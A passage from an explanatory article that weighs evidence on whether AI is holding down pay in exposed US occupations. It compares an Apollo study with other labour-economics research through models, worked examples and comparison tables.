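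This doesn't mean AI does a freelancer's job for 3% of the price, because some firms may have dropped the work or given it to their own employees, and Stevens could not see all the costs of using AI, such as extra engineers. Firms with an unusually high freelance share in one quarter would probably have fallen back toward normal even without AI. Stevens also notes that the heaviest users had been spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the drop may have begun before ChatGPT.

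Even if AI caused the whole drop, total spending cannot show whether firms bought less work or paid lower rates. The Apollo study also excludes these freelancers because its pay survey leaves out the self-employed. For employees, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in payroll records that employers adjusted mainly by changing the number of jobs rather than pay.

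### Lower skill requirements

AI could also lower pay by making a job easier to do. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models this with two assumptions. The first is that people with the expertise for a difficult task can also do easier ones, but not the other way around. The second is that every worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can hold the job.

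If a machine takes over the hardest tasks in a job, more people qualify for the job and their competition lowers pay, while employment rises. If the machine takes over the easy tasks, the people who remain spend their time on the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and pay rises, while employment falls.

For example, suppose AI makes a job so much easier that 20% more people would do it at the current wage. Suppose also that each 1% fall in pay leads employers to hire 1% more people and makes 1% fewer people willing to do the job. Pay would then settle 10% lower, with 10% more people employed.

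Autor and Thompson illustrate the theory with two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping, such as recording transactions | Checking stock against specifications, calculating prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
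| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Hourly pay | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more. A later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), says inventory work became "more accessible but less lucrative".

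The pattern holds beyond this pair. Autor and Thompson compared lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared from 303 occupations. They judged each task's expertise by its vocabulary, assuming that rare words tied to one field usually describe specialized work. Occupations that lost their more expert tasks tended to have falling relative pay and rising employment, while those that lost their simpler tasks tended to have rising relative pay and falling employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because each clerk got so much more done that employers needed fewer of them.

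One of their results fits poorly with the falling-demand explanation. Occupations that lost many tasks also lost jobs, whether or not those tasks required expertise, but their pay did not fall. If AI works like earlier automation, removing tasks from an occupation should reduce headcount more than pay, the opposite of what Edlich and Slok report.

It is hard to predict which kind of change AI will bring to a given job. If AI writes code and programmers check it, the job might become easier to enter, or checking might turn out to be the part that requires expertise. In their appendix, Edlich and Slok cite a PwC analysis of more than a billion job postings, which found faster growth in both pay and jobs where AI complements expertise than where it makes a job easier to enter. The pay result fits Autor and Thompson's theory, but the jobs result contradicts it. Edlich and Slok don't sort their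 own 11 occupations by the kind of change AI has brought.

### Weaker bargaining power

Pay can also fall behind because workers become less willing to leave or to ask for more. Economists call an employer's ability to pay less than workers' output is worth, because they cannot easily leave, monopsony power. In the standard model, the wage depends on how strongly the supply of workers to a single firm responds to what that firm pays:

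wage = marginal product × ε / (1 + ε)

The marginal product is the value of what one more worker adds to output. ε (epsilon) is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to work for the firm when it raises pay by 1%. When ε is high, workers readily move between employers, so the firm has to pay them close to their marginal product.

A firm with 100 workers at $32 an hour and an ε of 4 shows where the formula comes from. To hire one more person, the firm has to raise everyone's pay by 0.25%, or 8 cents an hour. The new worker therefore costs it $32 an hour in wages plus $8 in raises for the others. Hiring makes sense only if the worker produces at least $40 an hour, so the firm stops hiring at the point where workers produce $40 an hour and earn $32.

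Now suppose workers become afraid to leave and ε drops to 3. If they still produce $40, the wage falls to $30, a cut of about 6%, which is close to the gap Edlich and Slok report. Quits would fall, and nobody would have to lose a job.

If AI raises the worker's output in this example by 10%, to $44, and ε stays at 4, the wage also rises by 10%, to $35.20. Monopsony power still lets the firm keep a fifth of the value, but not all of the increase. If ε also falls to 3, the wage rises only to $33, and the firm gets $3 of the extra $4. Edlich and Slok's explanation therefore requires AI both to make workers more productive and to make it harder for them to leave.

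AI can also weaken workers' position by giving employers something to use in their place. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz (2026) the example of junior lawyers who could once demand 20% of what they billed and now bill more but get 10%. If such a lawyer's annual billings rose from $500,000 to $750,000, their pay would fall from $100,000 to $75,000 while their output rose by half. The dollar amounts are invented, and Keum's percentages are illustrative, not measured.

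The evidence that fear of AI is holding down pay is mostly the opinion of investment strategists. Axios quoted Phil Camporeale of JPMorgan Wealth Management, who said workers in exposed sectors were "more desperate in a way to keep their jobs" and were asking for less. Gizmodo reported that David Kelly, also of JPMorgan, made a similar argument on CNBC in September. Kelly noted that fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. He added that unemployment, at 4.1%, was better than in about 85% of the past 50 years, but people's view of how easy it was to find a job was better than in only about 60%.

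That difference could reflect fear of AI, but slow hiring would also explain it. When few firms are recruiting, people are right to think that jobs are hard to get, even if few workers are unemployed. Either explanation could also apply to the national quits rate, which Axios described as back to mid-2010s levels. That rate covers everyone from nurses to roofers, so it cannot show that people in exposed jobs in particular have become reluctant to leave.

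Workers' fear that AI could replace them could hold down pay even where AI is useless. Executives' constant talk of replacing people may be enough to create that fear. Employers would then pay less without any gain in productivity.

### Losing the jobs that pay a premium

Some jobs pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer that pays well to keep people motivated. Economists call the extra pay a rent. The term doesn't cover higher pay for scarce skills or dangerous work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms automate these jobs first because that saves them the most money.

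In a hypothetical example, a worker earns $28 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and software can do the same work for $24. The firm saves $4 an hour by buying the software, and the worker loses $8 an hour by moving to the other job. If the original job had paid $20, the firm would have kept the worker.

The economy as a whole loses in this example, because it spends $24 on software to free up labor worth $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this kind of waste offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The cost savings alone would have raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the net gain was only 0.3–1.3%. A firm can therefore profit from automation that adds little or nothing to total output.

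They estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than those workers could earn elsewhere. The loss of this premium accounts for about a fifth of the relative fall in pay among groups exposed to automation, and falling demand for their work accounts for most of the rest. The evidence for lost premiums is partly indirect. Among workers of similar age, education and background, automation lowered pay most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs that pay a premium are likely to be. Exposed groups also moved out of industries and occupations that paid more than their workers' characteristics would predict, and out of jobs that people rarely quit.

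In this account, workers lose their jobs and then earn less elsewhere. That drop in pay would largely be absent from the Apollo study's data, which show the average pay of people still in the occupation. The average would fall only if the best-paid jobs disappeared first. By a rough calculation, a 6.7% fall would require the loss of about a fifth of the jobs, if those jobs had paid 35% more than the rest. A job loss of that size is near the edge of the 95% range for Edlich and Slok's employment estimate.

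Among the 11 occupations, computer programmers are the best candidate for a fall in average pay caused by the loss of better-paid jobs. Their numbers fell 17.2% between 2022 and 2024, and their average real pay fell 6.1%. The job losses could account for that fall in pay if the lost jobs had paid about 38% more than the ones that remained. But the figures would look the same if employers had given their better-paid programmers the title of software developer.

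### Which explanation fits the Apollo results?

All four explanations predict lower pay, so the 6.7% cannot distinguish between them. Jobs and quits could.

| Explanation | Jobs in the occupation | Quits |
|---|---|---|
| Falling demand | Fall, especially if workers have alternatives | Rise if workers have alternatives |
| Lower skill requirements | Rise | Rise among experienced workers with better options |
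| Weaker bargaining power | Little change | Fall |
| Lost pay premiums | Fall | Rise, because the jobs people rarely quit are gone |

The paper summarizes its results as lower pay and no detectable change in jobs, which most resembles the pattern expected from weaker bargaining power. But the employment estimate is too imprecise to rule out any of the explanations in the table, and the study has no data on quits.

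The changes for individual occupations don't point to one explanation either. The table below sorts the 11 high-exposure occupations by whether their real pay and employment rose or fell between 2022 and 2024. The last column is calculated from the paper's labor force shares.

| Pay and jobs, 2022–2024 | Occupations | Share of the workers counted as affected |
|---|---|---|
| Pay up, jobs down | Customer service representatives, data entry keyers | 51% |
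| Both down | Programmers, wholesale sales representatives, medical transcriptionists, statistical assistants | 27% |
| Both up | Market research analysts, medical records specialists | 12% |
| Pay down, jobs up | Financial analysts, database architects, software testers | 10% |

The paper reports lower pay without job losses overall, but only three of the 11 occupations show that pattern, and they employ a tenth of the workers. The share rises to 29% if wholesale sales representatives are included, since their numbers fell by only 0.5%. Half of the workers are in occupations whose results look more like those of accounting clerks. Those results would make sense for customer service if chatbots now answer the simple questions and leave the harder ones to people, but then AI would be raising representatives' pay. Changes over two years are too noisy to show that this is happening, and pay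 in low-exposure office jobs rose by about the same amount.

Autor warned in comments to CNBC about the study that a job's exposure to AI is not enough to predict its pay or employment, according to 凤凰网's summary. He said these depend on whether the technology takes over the expert part of the work. Edlich and Slok's regression gives one average effect for all exposed jobs. Averaging the two clerical jobs in the same way would give a pay rise of 13%, which doesn't describe either job.

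### Are firms capturing the gains?

To support Edlich and Slok's claim that firms are keeping the gains from AI, a study would have to show that exposed workers produce more with it, that their pay has not kept up, and that the difference went to their employers. The Apollo paper has evidence only on pay. Even if productivity rose, the gains could have gone to customers through lower prices or to the companies that sell AI.

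Slok's later work makes the claim harder to support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reported on a 24 October note in which Slok wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the Magnificent 7 but flat across the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Slok also saw no lift from AI in a San Francisco Fed measure of productivity.

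Firms outside the largest technology companies can't be keeping the gains from AI if they haven't gained anything from it. Most of the 5.8 million workers whom Edlich and Slok count as affected are customer service and wholesale sales representatives, and few of them can be working for the Magnificent 7.

The two findings can still both be true, because the amounts are small. The $28 billion that Edlich and Slok estimate is about 0.3% of what American workers earn. If a company spends 30% of its revenue on pay, saving 0.3% of that pay would raise its profit margin by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to see in a chart. A productivity gain could also be too small to see. If AI made the exposed 4% of workers 10% more productive, overall output per worker would rise by about 0.4%.

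Slok's October note therefore doesn't disprove the claim, but it removes the most obvious source of support, and the paper provides no other. Slok also wrote that mainstream companies increasingly treat AI spending as a cost that reduces their margins. If so, some of them may be limiting raises to help pay for AI that hasn't yet paid off, which would be a very different reason for lower pay.

The firms in Stevens's data are a better example of employers saving money with AI, but they saved it by spending less on freelancers, which is closer to cutting jobs than to holding down the pay of existing employees.

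The New York Fed survey that Apollo cited in September, in which few firms using AI reported layoffs, does little to support the claim either. Firms can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, and layoff figures don't measure pay. Goldman Sachs sees more of an effect on jobs. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, reported that across service and other nonmanufacturing industries, higher AI use now goes with slower employment growth and higher unemployment, as Lichtenberg described. These industries differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that AI is the cause, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that AI isn't cutting jobs.

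### Employer power or technology?

Economists also disagree about whether technology is the root of the problem. In a 2024 Economic Policy Institute report, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that it mostly isn't. They write that in models where employers have power over pay, technology by itself is "largely neutral" in how it divides the benefits of growth. Employers with too much power can use a new technology to claim more of what their workers produce, but in a more balanced market the same technology could raise wages. Bivens and Zipperer blame policy decisions such as those that let unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value.

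Their argument fits the monopsony formula, in which workers get most of what AI adds to their output if ε is high and stays high. Bivens and Zipperer conclude that few policies aimed specifically at AI would help much, and that governments should strengthen workers' bargaining position in general. They wrote more than two years before the Apollo study.

They also argue that productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment or inequality. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980 to automation. Both claims could be true, because Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation had a large effect on pay but raised productivity very little. The years when it did the most harm therefore need not have been years of fast productivity growth.

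Higher pay could protect exposed workers or speed up their replacement. In the example of lost premiums, a raise would only make the $24 software more attractive. When the employer has monopsony power, a raise can instead protect jobs. The firm that pays $32 an hour has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so each additional worker costs it $40 an hour. It would therefore buy software that does the job for $36. If a union contract set everyone's pay at $35, another worker would cost only $35, and the software would no longer be worth buying. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony encourages too much automation because it works like a tax on hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's remedy is therefore more likely to work for workers who earn less than they would in a competitive market than for those who already earn a premium.

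Acemoglu puts more of the blame on the technology, or at least on how companies are developing it. He doesn't think the wage effects have begun yet. According to 凤凰网's summary, he told CNBC that many occupations still make little use of specialized AI tools and that some estimates of job replacement may be too high. He does see growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs.

His expectation that American workers will eventually lose more in pay than in jobs resembles the Apollo result, but the process may be different. In a country with a thin safety net, people who lose a job can't afford to search for long, so they soon take another for less money, and pay falls while total employment holds up. Many of them would move to other occupations, including ones with little exposure to AI, and compete with the people already there. That would weaken pay in the Apollo study's comparison group,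 so the measured gap would understate the harm.

Acemoglu also thinks that AI could help workers learn new skills and take on new tasks, but that the technology industry still invests mainly in automation. On that view, giving workers more bargaining power would not be enough, because much would still depend on what AI companies choose to build.

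## What do other studies find about pay in jobs exposed to AI?

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Edlich and Slok's regression, but other economists have studied pay in exposed jobs with different data. Their results range from a clear relative fall in pay to faster growth than in other jobs.

### The closest match

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses the same OEWS pay survey as Edlich and Slok, and also finds lower pay in more exposed occupations with no detectable change in employment. It measures exposure with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what a language model could do. By 2025, real median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9% behind pay in one at the 10th percentile.

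Their method avoids several of the Apollo study's problems. They compare occupations within the same industry and year, so a slump at technology companies doesn't count as an effect of AI unless it hit the exposed jobs there harder than the rest. They allow pay in jobs that people can do from home to change differently each year from pay in other jobs. They also convert old occupation codes to new ones, and keep only the 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry that appear in every year from 2018 to 2025. They give larger occupations more weight and use no cutoff between exposed and unexposed jobs. The pay estimates for 2025 share no survey panels with those for 2022, so pooling three years of answers distorts the results much less here than in Apollo's average for 2023 to 2025.

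Post-pandemic raises for low-paid workers could still explain part of the gap. Azar and colleagues exclude restaurants and childcare by studying six sectors built around office work, such as finance and professional services. But one of the six, administrative and support services, includes cleaning and security companies. If janitors and guards got large raises after 2021, office staff in the same industry would seem to have fallen behind. The control for remote work should remove some of this effect, since janitors can't work from home, but it doesn't control for low pay.

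The paper's newer evidence comes from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and job advertisements. By 2026, the same increase in exposure was associated with 8.7% lower advertised pay and 10.8% lower starting pay. Larger effects make sense here because employers can change their offers to new hires much sooner than they can change existing employees' pay.

Both figures have weaknesses. The starting pay is partly Revelio's prediction, based on employer, job title, location and seniority. Advertised pay is recorded directly, but the set of advertisements that state pay changed over time. New York City, California and Washington State began requiring employers to state pay in job advertisements between November 2022 and January 2023, around the time ChatGPT was released. Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm and year, which solves this problem only if the new rules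 affected a firm's advertisements for exposed jobs and other jobs in the same way.

Junior positions lost the most, about 7.5%, compared with 3.2% for mid-level positions and no significant change for senior ones. Age does not fully explain the difference, because people over 40 in junior positions also lost. The result is loosely consistent with the larger gap Edlich and Slok found among low earners, although a junior analyst may well earn more than a senior clerk.

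Azar and colleagues also have evidence on quits, which the Apollo paper lacks. In more exposed jobs, the share of workers moving straight to another employer each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, a drop of more than a quarter. The share leaving for long spells without work did not change. Of the four explanations for lower pay without job losses, weaker bargaining power fits this pattern best.

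If each missed move would have brought a 10% raise, missing them would have slowed average pay growth by only about 0.3 points a year. Most of the 4.9% would have to come from lower pay for people who stayed in or started these jobs. The study's turnover results may help explain that lower pay. Across the whole sample, a firm that pays 1% more loses workers at a rate about 2.3% lower. Since ChatGPT's release, this effect of pay on turnover has weakened in highly exposed jobs and barely changed in the least exposed ones.

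In the standard monopsony model, ε is about twice that response, or 4.5, so workers are paid 82% of what they add to output. By a rough calculation, ε would have to fall to about 3.5 for pay to drop 4.9% with output unchanged.

This supports Edlich and Slok's explanation better than anything in their own paper does, but only the part about employers' power. Neither OEWS nor Revelio measures productivity, so the study can't show that firms are keeping gains from AI. People may also be staying in their jobs simply because fewer firms are hiring for their kind of work.

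*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compared firms instead of occupations and found that starting pay at exposed firms fell 4.5% relative to the least exposed fifth. The loss grew with exposure, from little or nothing in the next fifth to about 8% in the most exposed. In Edlich and Slok's estimates, by contrast, the gap shrinks when they raise the cutoff to 0.6. The earlier study's claims have since become more cautious. The December 2025 abstract offered "causal evidence", while the August 2026 abstract mostly says that exposure "is associated with" lower pay.

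Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find a similar loss of mobility in government surveys. Since language models arrived, rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for exposed workers than for others. AI's positive effect on nominal wage growth has also weakened markedly, but it has not turned negative, so the pay results only partly support the view that AI is holding back wage growth.

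### Payroll records

The best American evidence against a large pay gap comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study with records through June. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms.

Their best-known result concerns young people's jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap comes from reduced hiring, not more departures, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

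On pay, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of real base salaries, whatever the workers' age or exposure. Because a drop in junior hiring can hide a fall in average pay, they also looked at two groups separately:

- Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. This agrees with Apollo's result in direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the differences small beside the gap of about 20 points in young workers' employment.
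- Among new hires, young people's starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. Older hires' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

The result for new hires conflicts with that of Azar and colleagues, who found that starting pay fell by about a tenth. Both teams study American workers and use Eloundou's ratings. ADP's records show what employers agreed to pay, so they are more trustworthy than Revelio's predictions of pay. But ADP's sample leans toward large firms and covers the whole economy, while Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm in office-based industries. A fall in pay in those industries might not show up in an average for the whole economy.

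Base salary also leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares. Wholesale sales representatives are the second-largest of Apollo's 11 occupations, and many of them earn commission. If employers had cut commissions, the drop would appear in the OEWS survey but not in the ADP figures.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their employment findings as descriptive, not causal. Without controls, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. When they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap falls to 9 points and is barely statistically significant. This control may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may do best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But it may also remove the effect of something else that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling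 during the pandemic.

The trend also began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs until mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, so the other 17 need another explanation. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

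Job advertisements show a similar slowdown in hiring. Dodini and Smith, two economists at the Dallas Fed, compared occupations within the same industry in Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (September 2026). By early 2025, an occupation had about 8% fewer openings for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of its tasks that AI can automate. They estimate that AI reduced total online job postings in the state by 2.6% in 2025. They also write that state records suggest AI has hurt the employment and earnings of recent graduates from Texas universities, but they give no figures for either.

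Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why base pay hasn't moved more if demand for this work has weakened. Employers may be slow to change pay, or AI may be taking over expert tasks in some jobs and simple tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay. If the first explanation is right, a pay gap could still appear in the payroll data later.

### Users and non-users in Denmark

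In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they use AI instead of relying on an exposure score. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, marketing and software development. (Apollo also has 11, but the lists differ.) They then matched 25,000 answers from late 2024 to official monthly records of pay and hours.

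Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if it didn't. Records show that users already earned more before ChatGPT existed, which a one-time survey would have missed. Since then, the two groups' earnings have moved together, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction during the first two years. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

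This could give some support to Edlich and Slok's argument. If workers produce more with AI and earn no more for it, someone else may be getting the benefit. But AI users' pay didn't fall behind either. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers overestimate how much time they save, or are content with the same pay for easier work.

This comparison can't detect a pay change that affects users and non-users equally. If chatbots made customer support cheaper and lowered pay for everyone in it, the estimated effect would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept", and they checked for it by looking at whole occupations. The 11 occupations accounted for a stable 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived. By a simple calculation, if their pay had fallen 6.7% relative to other jobs with no change in hours, their share of earnings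 would have dropped to about 18.9%.

The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. These users tended to move into better-paid jobs where chatbots are more useful, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

Most workers in these occupations in Denmark negotiate pay with their employer every year, so national agreements do not freeze their pay. The study's bigger limit is that its records end in December 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI use at work.

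### Firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) looks at US firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 and compares workers in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with everyone else at the same firm. It links a Census Bureau survey of businesses to W-2 forms, on which employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax authorities. It measures exposure by how closely an occupation's tasks resemble the AI work that people describe on their résumés.

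After AI adoption, exposed workers' pay grew on average 2 to 3 percentage points faster than their coworkers', and they were no more likely to be laid off. But at firms that cut staff, exposed workers did worse by 5.7 to 7.3 log points (roughly 6% to 7%), enough to turn the gain into a loss.

These results offer little evidence about chatbots, because the tax records end in 2023 and the firms had mostly adopted older kinds of AI. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may not capture the effects of newer models. They have also linked 2024 tax records to a survey with questions about chatbots, but had not released the results of that work when they presented the study in July.

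*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) covers a similar period, 2010 to 2023, and is by several of the same researchers. Its main results are about jobs, not pay, but they help explain why studies of AI disagree. The researchers used the résumés of employees who build AI systems to learn what each firm uses AI for, then matched those uses to the tasks in each occupation.

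A one-standard-deviation increase in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI cut the occupation's share of the firm's workforce by about 14.5% over five years. When the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could spend their time on the others, and a similar increase in concentration raised the share by about 7.5%. Firms that used AI also grew faster.

Within firms, highly paid jobs with high exposure to AI lost about 3.1% of employment relative to the least exposed jobs. Across the economy, though, these jobs gained slightly, because the firms that employ many such workers were the ones that grew.

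### Comparisons in which exposed pay grew faster

*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Dallas Fed, February 2026) found that average weekly pay had risen 8.5% since the fall of 2022 in the 10% of industries most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% nationally. In computer systems design, it had risen 16.7%. These figures are nominal, but adjusting them for inflation would not change their order. Employment fell 1% in the most exposed industries and 5% in computer systems design, while it grew about 2.5% nationally.

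Losing junior workers would raise average pay in these industries, but probably not by enough to explain how much faster pay grew in computer systems design than nationally. If the 5% of jobs that disappeared there had all paid half the industry's average, their loss would have raised the average by about 2.6%. Pay in the industry rose about 8.6% more than it did nationally.

Across 205 occupations, unlike across industries, Davis found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth. But this overall result combined opposite patterns, which appeared when Davis accounted for the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation out-earn beginners. The premium is under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers and marketing specialists. The table shows how annual wage growth differs when an occupation is one standard deviation more exposed to AI.

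| Experience premium in the occupation | Difference in annual wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 points |
| Median (40%) | −0.05 points, not significant |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 points |

Davis's explanation is that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks but not what they learn on the job. AI therefore competes with workers at all levels in jobs where experience matters little, but in jobs where it matters a lot, AI competes with beginners and makes experienced workers more useful.

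The pay losses are small even in occupations with no experience premium. If one such occupation were two standard deviations more exposed to AI than another, its pay would be less than 2% behind after three years.

Fortune (2025) reported that Vanguard, which like Apollo manages investments, wrote in December 2025 that the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI automation were outperforming the rest in both job growth and real pay. Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (2025) said the comparison covered the previous two years. According to the television station KEYT, real wage growth in the exposed occupations rose from 0.1% before the pandemic to 3.8% after it, while in all other occupations it rose from 0.5% to 0.7%.

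Vanguard took this as a sign that AI was making workers more productive. Its numbers don't establish that, just as Apollo's don't establish the opposite. Pay in office jobs could also have grown quickly because it was recovering from a few poor years, and Vanguard left 2020 to 2022 out of the comparison.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* compares companies around the world. From 2018 to 2025, staff costs per employee rose 24% at companies in the sectors most exposed to AI and 17% at those in the least exposed. The gap was about 3 percentage points in 2022 and had grown to 7 by 2025. The sample covers about 39,000 companies that had annual revenue of at least $50 million and survived the whole period. PwC does not mention adjusting for inflation.

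PwC assigns exposure by sector, so everyone at an insurer counts as exposed, including receptionists. A company that replaced clerks with engineers would also appear to have raised pay. PwC says its figures suggest that workers are sharing in the gains from AI, but the evidence is too indirect to show this, particularly for customer service representatives.

### Higher pay for AI skills

Another PwC figure often cited in these discussions is the pay premium for AI skills. Jobs whose advertisements mention skills such as machine learning or prompt engineering offer 62% more pay than jobs that don't require AI skills, up from 57% in the previous year's report. This is compatible with Apollo's finding because it describes a different group of people. A job is exposed to AI if the technology can do its tasks, whatever the worker knows. A data entry keyer has one of the most exposed jobs in Apollo's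 list but would rarely qualify for the premium.

PwC's 62% premium comes from comparing all the job advertisements in a sector that mention AI skills with all those that don't, without adjusting for education, experience or location. It therefore doesn't measure what someone would gain by learning to use AI, although PwC illustrates it with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. In consumer markets, where the premium is 118%, the method probably compares data scientists with shop assistants. The figures also cover only one year, so they don't measure how pay has changed since AI arrived.

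According to PwC, advertised pay rose 37% between 2021 and 2025 in occupations where AI takes over the simpler tasks and 26% in those where it takes over the expert ones. PwC calls this "42% faster" growth in its headline, because 37 is 42% more than 26.

### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Unit compared | Exposure measure | Pay in exposed group | Employment in exposed group |
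|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Occupations | Claude use | −6.7%, real | No detectable change |
| Azar and colleagues | Occupations within industries | Eloundou's ratings | −4.9%, real | No detectable change |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations, by age | Eloundou's ratings | Little difference in real base pay | −19% at ages 22–25 |
| Dodini and Smith | Occupations within Texas industries | Claude use | No figure | About 8% fewer openings per 10 points |
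| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish users and non-users | Workers' own answers | No effect above 2% | No change |
| Chequer and colleagues | Coworkers | Match with AI work on résumés | Growth 2–3 points faster | No extra layoffs |
| Hampole and colleagues | Occupations within firms | Match with AI work on résumés | Not a main outcome | −3.1% within firms, slight gain overall |
| Davis | Industries | Felten's ratings | +8.5% against +7.5%, nominal | −1% against +2.5% |
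| Davis | Occupations | Felten's ratings | No relationship | No figure |
| Vanguard | Occupations | About 100 most exposed jobs | 3.8% growth against 0.7%, real | Faster growth |
| PwC | Companies, by sector | Updated version of Felten's ratings | +24% against +17% since 2018 | +52% against +36% |

Even with accurate data, a study of individual workers can find that pay fell while a study of average pay across companies or industries finds that it rose. Suppose a company has 50 senior workers who earn $120,000 and 50 juniors who earn $60,000. If AI lowers everyone's pay by 2% and 20 juniors leave without being replaced, average pay rises from $90,000 to about $95,600, or 6%, even though every remaining worker earns less.

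In Apollo's appendix, average real pay for computer programmers fell 6.1% between 2022 and 2024. In Davis's data, however, the computer systems design industry had some of the fastest pay growth. Both figures can be right because the industry also employs managers, developers and sales staff, and many programmers work in other industries. Neither figure measures the change in pay for a typical programmer who kept the same job.

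The choice of exposure measure matters just as much. Dodini and Smith use one set of scores from Anthropic and put the automatable share of a medical records technician's tasks at nearly 5%. Edlich and Slok use another set from Anthropic and give medical records specialists a score of 0.67. Software development and web design are among the most exposed kinds of work in the first set, but software developers and web developers fall below Apollo's cutoff in the second.

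Different measures also cover different kinds of workers. If Davis is right that AI lowers pay where experience counts for little and raises it where experience counts for a lot, a list weighted toward call centers and data entry will show a loss, while one weighted toward lawyers and analysts will show a gain. By Davis's figures, the effect turns from negative to positive at an experience premium of roughly 49%. That could explain part of the gap between the results for Apollo's 11 occupations and Vanguard's 100, and it would mean that AI has no single effect on exposed workers' pay.

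The starting point matters too, because Vanguard measures how fast pay grew after the pandemic and Apollo measures how high it was compared with earlier years. Suppose, in another invented case, that pay in exposed jobs relative to other jobs was 100 from 2015 to 2020, fell to 96 in 2021 and 92 in 2022, then recovered to 93, 94 and 95 over the next three years. Exposed workers' pay would have risen about 3% relative to other workers' pay since 2022, but its average relative level in 2023 to 2025 would still be 4.6% below the 2015 to 2022 average. Vanguard's method would show a gain for these workers, while Apollo's would show a loss, even though the whole decline happened before ChatGPT was in use.

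Pay in many office jobs probably followed a path like this, since pay rose so much faster for low-paid workers in 2021 and 2022. But average pay in Apollo's 11 occupations slipped further behind between 2022 and 2024 instead of recovering.

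## Is AI holding down pay and living standards across the United States?

American pay was rising more slowly than prices in late 2026, but the effect that Edlich and Slok describe can explain very little of this. Even if AI caused the whole 6.7% gap, it would have lowered average pay by about a quarter of 1% over three years. Real wage growth fell by nearly five times that amount between September 2025 and September 2026, mostly because prices rose faster.

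### What has happened to real wages?

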